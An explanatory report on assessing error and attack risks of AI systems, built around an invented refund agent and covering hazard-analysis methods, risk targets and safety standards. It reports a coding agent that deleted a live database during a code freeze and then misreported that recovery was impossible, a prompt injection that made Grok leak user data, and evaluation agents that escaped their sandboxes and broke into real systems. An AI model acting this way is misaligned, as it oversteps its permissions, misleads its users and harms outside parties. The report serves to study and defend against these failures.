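# How errors and attacks are assessed as risks of AI systems

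## The two risks and the terms used to describe them

An AI system is software, usually one or more trained models together with the data, tools and permissions around them. Like other software, it poses two main risks. Error risk is the risk of harm from a system going wrong when nobody is trying to make it do so. Attack risk is the risk of harm from a person or program deliberately making a system misbehave. Anyone who releases, buys or regulates an AI system has to assess both, and evidence about one is little help in assessing the other.

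A well-known error happened in July 2025, when the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. An agent is an AI system that can use tools, for instance to run commands, as well as produce text. Lemkin's project was under a code freeze, which forbids any change to the live system. Fortune (2025), citing his posts, reported that the agent ran commands anyway and deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the restore function would not work, and he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its restore function and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

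Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker instead of its user. *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) describes an example involving Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant. A researcher at the security firm Adversa showed that an attacker could place disguised instructions on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it followed those instructions and sent the user's chats and personal data to an address the attacker controlled. Grok was still leaking data in August, two months after the warning. Criminals also use prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

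Lemkin and the Grok user both made ordinary requests of a product that had access to something valuable. The cases differ because a stranger chose part of Grok's input.

### Faults, failures and hazards

Much of the vocabulary for both risks comes from dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably trust a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. The cause of a failure is a fault, which here means a defect in the system. A fault can lie dormant for years. When something activates it, part of the system enters a wrong state, which may or may not reach the user as a failure. The paper uses "error" only for this wrong state, a narrower sense than the everyday one in "error risk". In the Replit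 case, the missing barrier between the agent's workspace and the live database was a fault that existed before the failure, which was the deletion of records.

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as an agent holding working credentials for a live database. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows established practice in scoring a hazard's risk as the probability that the hazard becomes real multiplied by the severity of the result. Khlaaf starts from hazards because the path from a single failure to an accident is often hard to trace, and because harm can occur without any failure.

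Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the reliability over $n$ uses is

$$R(n) = (1-p)^n .$$

A hypothetical AI agent reads customers' messages and receipts for an online shop and pays refunds through a payment tool. If it mishandles one request in a thousand on average, it has about a 37% chance of handling a thousand requests without a failure. This figure is meaningless without a written definition of mishandling and a description of the requests the agent will face. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore accept a reliability claim only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

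Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm done by the system to people, property or surroundings. A system can have either safety or reliability without the other. Suppose the shop sells medical supplies and has a policy of cancelling a customer's pending orders whenever that customer asks for a refund. An agent that carries out the policy every time is perfectly reliable, but a diabetic who returns one faulty item loses next month's supplies. An agent that passes four requests in ten to the staff unanswered is unreliable but harms almost nobody. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.

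Security means protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against deliberate interference, so that people cannot read or alter what they should not and authorised users can still do their work. A system can be safe in ordinary use and still be insecure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives well but can be hacked remotely, and the reverse example of a medical system that guards its data well but gives biased advice.

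### An average and a maximum

The two risks differ mathematically, and most differences in method follow from this. Write $x$ for an input to the system, $L(x)$ for the loss to expect when the system receives it, and $P(x)$ for the share of such inputs in ordinary use. Let $A$ be the set of inputs an attacker is able to supply. Then

$$R_{\text{error}} = \sum_x P(x)\,L(x), \qquad R_{\text{attack}} = \max_{x \in A} L(x).$$

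Error risk is the average loss over the inputs a system receives in ordinary use, while attack risk is the worst loss over the inputs an attacker can choose. An input that appears once in a million requests barely changes the average, but an attacker who knows about it can send it every time.

For example, two versions of the refund agent might differ in how much they can pay out on their own. Agent A can pay up to 5,000 dollars. Agent B handles unclear messages less well, but a fixed limit in the payment tool stops it from paying more than 100 dollars without a member of staff. These figures are invented.

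| Input | Share of ordinary use | Loss with A (dollars) | Loss with B (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request, valid receipt | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| One message about two orders | 4% | 5 | 20 |
| Blurred photograph of a receipt | 1% | 20 | 50 |
| Receipt with hidden instructions to pay a thief | 0% | 5,000 | 100 |
| **Average over ordinary use** | | **0.40** | **1.30** |
| **Worst input an attacker can choose** | | **5,000** | **100** |

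Agent A has a much lower error risk than the other agent but a much higher attack risk. Testing on ordinary requests would not reveal the attack risk, because those requests never contain hidden instructions. If hidden instructions arrived at a steady rate, A would become the costlier agent once they made up more than about one request in 5,400. The actual rate varies because thieves send more of the attacks that make money, so the frequency of attack depends partly on the system being assessed.

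Both formulas are simplifications. The maximum is best read as an upper bound, because it leaves out how likely an attack is and assumes that the attacker wants to cause the largest possible loss, when most want money or data for themselves. The average, by contrast, can hide a rare disaster. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compute a safety score from the probability of a violation and its expected severity. They leave that score out of their overall reliability figure because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine once averaged with everything else.

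Engineers dealt with the same contrast between random errors and deliberate attacks long before AI. Lin and colleagues give the example of protecting a message in transit. To detect random noise, the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again to see whether the two match. Noise seldom alters a message in a way that leaves the numbers matching, but a person who intercepts the message can change it and compute a new checksum. To prevent this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

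### What learned software changes

A worn bearing fails at a random moment, so its maker can measure an average time between failures. Failures in ordinary software are systematic, meaning that they come from the design, data or specification rather than from wear, and recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf therefore objects to applying hardware failure-rate methods to software. A software failure rate depends partly on how often users create the conditions that trigger a fault. If a shop starts selling abroad and foreign orders trigger such faults more often, its refund agent's error risk may double even if the agent is unchanged.

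Learned software has all these problems, and they are harder to solve. Nobody can write out the correct response to every message a customer might send, so there is no complete specification to test against. Avižienis and colleagues had already allowed for service that meets its specification but is still unacceptable to the user, which reveals a fault in the specification. They conceded that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Such cases were marginal in their taxonomy but are normal for conversational systems.

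The system's behaviour also depends on data. According to Khlaaf, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. In traditional safety engineering, assessors gain much of their confidence from reading the design and checking that the developers built the system rigorously. That evidence is weaker for a learned component, so assessors have to rely more on observing what the system does.

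An AI system's behavior can vary from one run to the next. The refund agent may approve a request on Monday and refuse the identical request on Tuesday. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as a separate part of reliability because average accuracy does not measure it. An agent that always succeeds on the same half of its tasks and an agent that succeeds half the time on every task both score 50%, but the operator can learn which tasks to send elsewhere only with the first agent. Variation also means that attackers can succeed by repeating an attack that failed. If a malicious message works on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it twenty times has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of at least one success.

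In a conventional refund program, the code holds the instructions and the form holds the customer's data, so text typed into the form stays data unless a programmer has made a mistake. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the words on the receipt as one stream of text. It has learned, more or less well, to distinguish instructions from material to be processed, but no hard boundary separates them. The lack of a boundary makes prompt injection possible and is why filters give only partial protection. In the Grok attack, according to SC Media, the filters examined the incoming text as it stood and so missed instructions that became readable only when the model processed them.

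### Cases that strain the division

Attackers often rely on ordinary mistakes. An exploit is a deliberate act, but in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, the weakness it uses is typically a software flaw that a developer left behind unknowingly. Suppose the refund agent confuses day and month on foreign receipts and so accepts some that have expired. As long as customers only find this by accident, it adds a little to error risk. Once somebody posts the trick online, the same fault also adds to attack risk, perhaps a great deal. The fault therefore belongs in both assessments, with a different number in each, and repairing it lowers both risks.

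Misuse by legitimate users is harder to classify. A customer who gets a refund by falsely reporting a missing parcel has deceived the shop, but the agent has applied the refund policy as the shop wished. If a customer instead talks the agent into breaking the policy, the agent has misbehaved, and this is an attack even though the customer has a real account and a real order. Lin and colleagues also sort misuse by intent. They treat relying on a chatbot's wrong medical advice as a safety matter, and deliberately manipulating a model to get around its restrictions as a security matter. But intent can be hard to judge. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the cloud company had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, as a measure against abuse, and has said it will stop. The company saw itself as the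 defender, but its motive makes little difference to what the agents have to withstand, which is a stranger choosing inputs to extract data.

The hardest cases came in the summer of 2026, when two AI companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and entered other people's systems. Both companies had been measuring how well their models could break into computers, with the usual safeguards reduced. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. They mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise, and one continued even after recognising that its target was real. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and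 the road ahead* (2026) that its models had worked around the controls isolating them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation had also found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

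The companies explain these events differently. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend), though it grants that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. It says the way out was already open and no model deliberately tried to escape, although ABC News described an escape in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI describes its models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Pan and colleagues rightly avoid a single label and find failures at four levels in such incidents: a technical path to the outside, an agent that did not stop at the edge of its test environment, unauthorised effects on real systems, and weak oversight of the whole arrangement.

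By the definitions above, these events fall under error risk, since nobody was trying to make the systems misbehave. But the averaging formula suits them poorly, because an agent that persists at a difficult task tries one route after another and so tends to find weak points that ordinary use would rarely reach. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, about one in 23,500. That rate is misleading for an agent that searches in this way, though it would reassure most assessors of an ordinary product. Whoever assesses the agent's containment should therefore look for the worst case, as if facing an attacker. For the organisations whose systems the agents entered, the same events were intrusions and so fall under attack risk.

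### Intent, safety and security

Anthropic's incidents also bear on a dispute about the word "safety". Anthropic says that its models did what the evaluation required, mostly while mistaken about their surroundings, but real organisations still suffered intrusions. Khlaaf had argued three years earlier that many AI developers equate safety with a system doing what its designers intend. Khlaaf points out that, in engineering terms, an intention is a requirement, a statement of what the system is for. Safety concerns the harm that may result from pursuing that requirement, as well as from failing to meet it. A self-driving car, for example, may be required to take the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit, so a car can meet the first requirement while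 violating the second.

Khlaaf argues that good intentions do not reveal hazards nobody has looked for, and that a risk assessment is necessary however good the specification. This seems correct, even though a defender of alignment research could answer that a fully aligned system would be safe by definition, because "human values" surely include not harming bystanders. The case of the diabetic customer is a small example, since the shop meant no harm and its agent obeyed. A safety assessment should still include evidence of alignment, because OpenAI's incident shows that departure from intent can itself be a serious hazard.

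Writers agree less on whether safety and security should remain separate subjects. Lin and colleagues want to separate them by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering adversaries, because the two call for different skills, rules and tools, such as a checksum for accidents and a secret key for adversaries. Khlaaf separates them by the direction of harm, with safety protecting the surroundings from the system and security protecting the system from its surroundings. The two criteria can classify the same event differently. When a hidden instruction makes the refund agent send a customer's money to a thief, Lin and colleagues see a security breach that causes a safety failure. On Khlaaf's account, the instruction is a threat to the system and the customer's loss is a harm the system causes. A safety assessment can cover both, since a threat is one kind of hazard. Other writers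 use "safety" for both subjects. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety.

The case for keeping the two methods separate is stronger. A team that looks only at averages will pass Agent A, and a team that thinks only of attackers may never notice the blurred receipts. The methods can share a list of hazards, however. A refund sent to the wrong account costs the customer the same whatever the cause, so it needs one entry in the list, with an estimate from each method. Avižienis and colleagues describe a similar convergence, in which the dependability community recognized that non-malicious faults were only part of its problem, and security specialists learned to give integrity and availability as much attention as confidentiality. An operator reading a log can rarely establish intent, so intent is a poor guide to which estimate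 an event belongs in. It is usually easier to establish who was in a position to choose the input.

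## Setting the scope and the tolerable level of risk

A failure rate is meaningful only for a particular system doing a particular job. An assessor therefore begins by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions, then lists the hazards, rates them and sets a target for each serious one. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. For example, an assessor who leaves a system's payment tool outside the boundary will list no hazards that involve paying the wrong person.

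The refund agent is the example throughout, with invented figures. The shop sells medical supplies and receives 500,000 refund requests a year. For each request, the agent looks up the order, decides whether to pay, refuse or refer the case to staff, and emails the customer. A separate program checks every payment and email before it goes out.

### The boundary and the operating conditions

The boundary includes the model, the shop's written instructions, the order database, the payment and email tools with their permissions, the checking program and the staff who handle difficult cases. A boundary around the model alone would be too narrow, because the model only produces text, and it takes a tool to send a customer's address to a stranger.

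Some failures arise from several parts of a system together. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. The repair is wrong, though no part has clearly failed on its own. Other failures start in ordinary code near the model. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a faulty calculation in a self-driving car produces "not a number" instead of a speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. The assessment should cover people as well as software wherever safety depends on what those people do. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts an operator who must respond to an alarm as part of the safety system.

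The boundary also affects whose losses count. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI company and drew the boundary around that company. They concede that this appears to understate the stakes, since a theft of the company's technology could also endanger society, but they found that a wider boundary would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements. Their choice is fair for a company's internal engineering, but a shop that counted only its own losses would leave out the harm to a customer whose medical purchases were exposed, and would count only having to apologise and perhaps pay a fine.

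Operating conditions are the stated users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which a claim about the system is meant to hold. Khlaaf borrows the idea from self-driving cars, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. For AI systems in general, Khlaaf proposes describing the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability) and the assets at stake. The refund agent's conditions might be customers in one country, messages in English, orders from the past year and the current versions of the model and tools. They should also include some hostile messages, because Pan and colleagues count expected attacks as part of the conditions.

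Evidence gathered under these conditions is no longer valid when the conditions change. Under Pan and colleagues' approach, the shop would document every change to a prompt, policy, model or tool and retest whatever the change affects.

### Assessing a use or assessing a model

Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Such a model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess them all, and the harm a flaw does depends on the use. An invented detail may not matter in a poem but could kill someone in a prescription. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against stated airworthiness requirements. They have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every domain, and Khlaaf thinks it unproductive to suppose that AI assessors must first work out how to assess a model for every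 use.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from an engineering perspective in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They work only on agents built for one task, because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes it hard to define safe behaviour precisely.

This position is hard to apply to general-purpose models because developers release them before anyone knows what people will do with them. A shop, a hospital and a fraudster may each find a use for the same model after it goes on sale. The fraudster will not assess the risks, so fraud goes unassessed unless the developer considers it. Laws in California and the European Union already require developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks. Carlucci and colleagues describe evaluation of the model itself as the dominant approach for such systems, but find that no risk-management standard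 for general-purpose AI exists yet.

This is a good reason for developers to assess a model before release, but each use still needs to be assessed. A developer can measure how often a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, but cannot know that in one particular shop, obeying them once would expose medical records. Aviation regulators similarly certify engines separately from aircraft, and an aircraft with an approved engine still needs its own approval.

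### Finding the hazards

Methods for finding hazards differ mainly in where the search starts. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The analyst asks how each part could fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. In the usual form, which *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) summarises, the analyst also scores each failure for probability, significance and ease of detection. These scores determine a risk priority number.

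An analyst builds a fault tree by putting an unwanted event at the top and working down through its possible causes. Engineers first used the method in 1961 to study a missile launch control system, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025). An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. In the shop, a customer's data reaches a stranger if the agent misaddresses an email and the check misses it, or if a member of staff sends the data by hand. The smallest sets of causes that can produce the top event are called minimal cut sets. Here one set contains the agent's mistake and the check's failure to catch it, and another contains only the staff member's mistake, which the check does not prevent.

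Khlaaf considers both methods unsuitable for measuring the safety of AI systems. They were developed for physical parts that fail at random, and they focus on defects in components, so they can miss failures that emerge only from the whole system. Khlaaf still accepts FMEA as a way to find defects in individual components within a broader assessment.

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to cover failures in the model and its data, in an agent's loop of planning and acting, in the agent's conduct, and in networks of agents. Each entry lists typical causes, warning signs and controls. For unsafe actions, possible causes include ambiguous procedures and excessive permissions, and one warning sign is an attempt to run a destructive command. The controls include narrower permissions, an independent check on actions and a way to reverse them. Another entry covers hidden instructions and poisoned sources,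 so the same table can be used for the risks of both errors and attacks.

The adapted table needs no failure rates, so Khlaaf's complaint about random failures does not apply to it. It also covers many interactions between parts. But each entry still begins with something going wrong, so the table can miss harm that begins in other ways.

INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, gives the example of a spacecraft whose software concluded that it had landed and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The engines did as the software commanded. For systems that are unsafe without being unreliable, INCOSE recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain the method for practitioners, and *RL-STPA* (2026) divides it into five steps:

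1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the system's boundary.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Go through the control actions and ask how each could be unsafe, for instance if the controller takes it, omits it or takes it at the wrong time.
4. Work out why an unsafe action might occur.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

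The refund agent's control actions include cancelling a customer's pending orders, as shop policy requires. An analyst using STPA would ask when this action could be hazardous, and would soon think of the diabetic customer. FMEA would probably miss the problem, because the agent is working as intended. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that STPA can anticipate, and the shop's policy has both.

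Doshi and colleagues adapted the steps to agents and tried them on a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues about it, disclosing details of the appointment. This happens without an attacker or a faulty tool. To anticipate such cases, the analyst lists everyone the agent affects and what they value, then identifies a possible loss for each value. For privacy, the loss is a leak of private information. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause the loss and writes a requirement against it. In this case, emails about events must leave out private information unless the user has explicitly authorised including it. The shop could adopt almost the same rule.

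STPA also has weaknesses. It gives no probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists of hazards from the same material. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make judgements open to inspection but don't remove them. Much of the praise for STPA also comes from people who teach or use it. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, reports that a team at Google used it to find critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed, saving months of rework. This is encouraging, but it is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Even if she is right, these tools can still be useful for the causes they cover.

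For an agent with tools, it makes sense to start with STPA while the design can still change. A fault tree is worth building for the few harms whose probability has to be estimated. The adapted FMEA is most useful later, when the shop has to decide what to monitor in each part. *RL-STPA* describes STPA as a worst-case method, which makes it suitable for attack risk too, but the analyst still has to ask what an attacker could reach.

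### Rating severity and likelihood

The hazards go into a register. In Khlaaf's template, each entry records the source of a hazard, what triggers it, whom it affects, its possible effects, the proposed remedy, and the risk rating before and after the remedy. One entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data represents some groups poorly. The trigger is using the classifier on a patient with non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer.

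Khlaaf grades severity in four steps. Minor hazards do no long-term harm, major ones cause injury or a consequential error for a few people, critical ones affect many people, and catastrophic ones include death. With these grades, part of the refund agent's register might look like this:

| Hazard | Severity | The shop's response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can cancel supplies that a customer depends on | Catastrophic | Change the policy so that a refund no longer cancels other orders |
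| The agent can send one customer's medical purchases to someone else | Major | At most one such exposure in ten years |
| The agent can pay a refund into the wrong account | Minor | At most 50 a year, which the shop makes good |
| The agent can leave a request unanswered | Minor | Count the cases and review them monthly |

The shop does not need a failure rate for the cancelled supplies, because it can remove that hazard altogether. For the other hazards, it has to weigh severity against likelihood. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with a priority in each cell. An example in IEC 61508, the international standard for automatic protection systems, has six levels of likelihood and four of severity. Its cells fall into four classes of risk, from unacceptable in any circumstances to acceptable as it stands.

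Matrices are easy to use but lose a great deal of information. Suppose a matrix counts 1 to 10 events a year as medium likelihood and 10 to 100 as high, and counts a loss of 1,000 to 10,000 dollars per event as medium severity. It would treat three invented hazards as follows:

| Hazard | Events a year | Loss per event (dollars) | Likelihood and severity | Expected yearly loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
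| Duplicate refunds | 1.1 | 1,100 | Medium, medium | 1,210 |
| Refunds on forged receipts | 9 | 9,000 | Medium, medium | 81,000 |
| Refunds on expired orders | 11 | 1,100 | High, medium | 12,100 |

Duplicate refunds rank the same as forged receipts, although forged receipts cost about 67 times as much. Expired orders rank above forged receipts but cost less than a sixth as much.

Such results also occur outside contrived cases. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Different users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because placing a hazard in a category takes judgement. Matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and Cox found that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at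 random. This is a concern for assessing AI agents, because Pan and colleagues report that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which a matrix based on the American military standard MIL-STD-882C reverses the ranking of two fuel leaks. Khlaaf's risk index comes from a later version of that standard, so its rankings call for caution too. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against qualitative ranking, even after considering the usual defence that it is simple and transparent and needs little data.

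A matrix is good enough for deciding which hazards to study first. Once the shop has rough estimates of frequency and loss, it should multiply them and keep the numbers. The frequency of attacks is so hard to predict that the shop can assess them more reliably by recording how bad a successful attack would be and what access the attacker would need.

### Setting the targets

A target sets how much risk may remain. Societies decide what is tolerable in different ways, but here the shop has simply decided that the agent may cause at most one serious exposure of customer data in ten years. An exposure is serious if one customer's medical purchases, address or payment details reach someone else.

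IEC 61508 provides a scale for such targets for safety functions, which are parts of a system, such as the shop's checking program, that prevent a particular harm. Engineers compare the risk without the function to the tolerable risk, and the difference determines which safety integrity level (SIL) the function must meet.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
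|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. An emergency shutdown valve may go years without one, so engineers ask how likely it is to fail when a demand occurs. For a function in constant use, they ask what its hourly rate of dangerous failures is.

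The shop's own target translates easily into a rate per request. Ten years bring five million requests, so the tolerable rate is

$$\frac{1}{10 \times 500{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-7},$$

or 2 in 10 million. This looks far stricter than SIL 4, but only if one mistakes a request for a demand. One exposure in ten years is about 1 in 88,000 hours, which is slightly too frequent even for SIL 1. The rate per request is so low because the shop handles about 57 requests an hour, day and night. Anyone who quotes a target should therefore give its unit.

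Confirming 2 in 10 million by testing the whole system would take an impractical number of tests, so the shop divides the target between the agent and the check. An exposure requires the agent to attempt a bad action and the check to miss it, which is an AND gate in the fault tree. Jahanian gives the general rule for such a gate, which in this case reads

$$\Pr(\text{exposure}) = \Pr(\text{bad action}) \times \Pr(\text{check misses it} \mid \text{bad action}).$$

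If the check misses 1 bad action in 1,000, the agent itself may fail at a rate of

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-7}}{10^{-3}} = 2 \times 10^{-4},$$

or 2 times in 10,000. The agent would then attempt about 100 bad actions a year, and the check would miss one of them every ten years.

This multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, meaning that the check catches the agent's actual mistakes as reliably as it catches bad actions in general. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence. The failures are not independent if, for instance, the same confusing message causes both the agent and the check to fail.

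Missing only 1 bad action in 1,000 is also a strong claim. Staff could not match it, judging by the figures HSE uses for industrial control systems. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly on 1 demand in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, that rate falls to 1 in 100 at best. If the shop replaced the checking program with staff who performed at that best level, the agent could be allowed to fail only 2 times in 100,000.

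The agent's target of 2 in 10,000 falls within the per-demand range for SIL 3, but reaching it would not give the agent a SIL. Developers earn a SIL for software largely by building and checking it with methods that get more rigorous at each higher level. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that many of these methods, including formal verification and comprehensive testing, did not carry over to learned models. The shop could seek a SIL for the checking program if that program is conventional code, and it can still test the agent against the 2 in 10,000 target.

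None of these rates covers attacks, so the shop instead sets a limit on the loss an attack may cause. No outsider should be able to obtain more than one other customer's record, however many messages they send.

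## Which standards and laws apply, and what they demand

The shop in the example chose its own limit of one serious exposure of customer data in ten years. Few laws or standards would have supplied that figure. Most rules for AI systems prescribe a process, such as listing hazards, testing and keeping records. A few set a level, which is a figure that the system must meet and that a test can check. An assessor reading a certificate needs to know which kind of rule it refers to, because a provider can follow a demanding process and still release a system that fails often.

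### Finding the rules that apply

The applicable rules depend on the product, the country, the use and the organisation's role. Software that controls a car's brakes falls under the car industry's standards whether or not it learns. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, an organisation's duties depend heavily on its role. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The shop is a provider if it commissions the refund agent and runs it under its own name. If it rents a finished agent, it is a deployer and has fewer duties.

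The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a system can be high-risk on product safety grounds, for instance when it serves as a safety component of a regulated product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, grading exams and judging creditworthiness. The refund agent fits neither description, so the high-risk rules do not bind the shop. Customers must still be told that they are dealing with an AI system, and EU data protection law requires the shop to secure their data.

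Standards are voluntary, but a contract can make one binding and a regulator can accept one as proof of compliance. In the EU, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks each published standard against the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains. The presumption starts only once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, so a draft gives a provider useful guidance but no legal protection.

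### Error standards that grade rigour by consequence

The main standards for errors in safety-critical software are IEC 61508 for automatic protection systems in general, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft. In all three, developers must work more rigorously when a failure would do more harm.

IEC 61508 lists software techniques and grades each one for each SIL, up to "highly recommended". Formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and prove what a program does, have no recommendation at SIL 1 and are highly recommended at SIL 4. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

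ISO 26262 grades each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm) and by controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm). As Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous and how independent the development and checking must be. The levels run from A to D. For events that can cause injury, the standard's table gives the same results as adding up three scores:

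$$S + E + C = 7 \rightarrow \text{A}, \quad 8 \rightarrow \text{B}, \quad 9 \rightarrow \text{C}, \quad 10 \rightarrow \text{D}.$$

Severity and controllability are scored up to 3 and exposure up to 4. A high controllability score means that people can do little to prevent harm. If the three scores total less than 7, only ordinary quality management is required. For example, a car drifting out of its lane at speed might score 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If most drivers could correct the drift, controllability scores 2 and the event is rated ASIL C. If nobody is at the wheel, controllability scores 3 and the rating rises to ASIL D. ISO 26262 also includes failure rates, such as fewer than one failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D, but these apply to random hardware faults, not software.

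DO-178C sets a number of objectives for each software level and, at the top three levels, how much of the code the tests must exercise:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, with proof that it can change its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
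| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not set a failure rate for any software level. A developer reaches Level A, the strictest, by meeting the standard's objectives, and engineers infer from experience that such software rarely fails.

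This inference depends on a specification. Developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it. Code that matches no requirement counts as a defect, and a test passes when the output agrees with the requirement. The refund agent's model has no such requirements for most of what it does. Its program performs much the same multiplications and additions on every message, so a handful of tests would exercise nearly every line. What the agent has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can trace a single weight to a rule about receipts. Full coverage of the code would therefore not show whether the agent can distinguish an order date from a delivery date.

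A developer can set a requirement for the overall result, for example that the agent must read 99.9% of receipt dates correctly. Testers can measure this, but it does not define the right answer for every smudged receipt. The checking program fits these standards better, because a programmer can implement a short rule such as "No email may contain another customer's address" in ordinary code, and can trace and test it.

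### What newer standards add for AI

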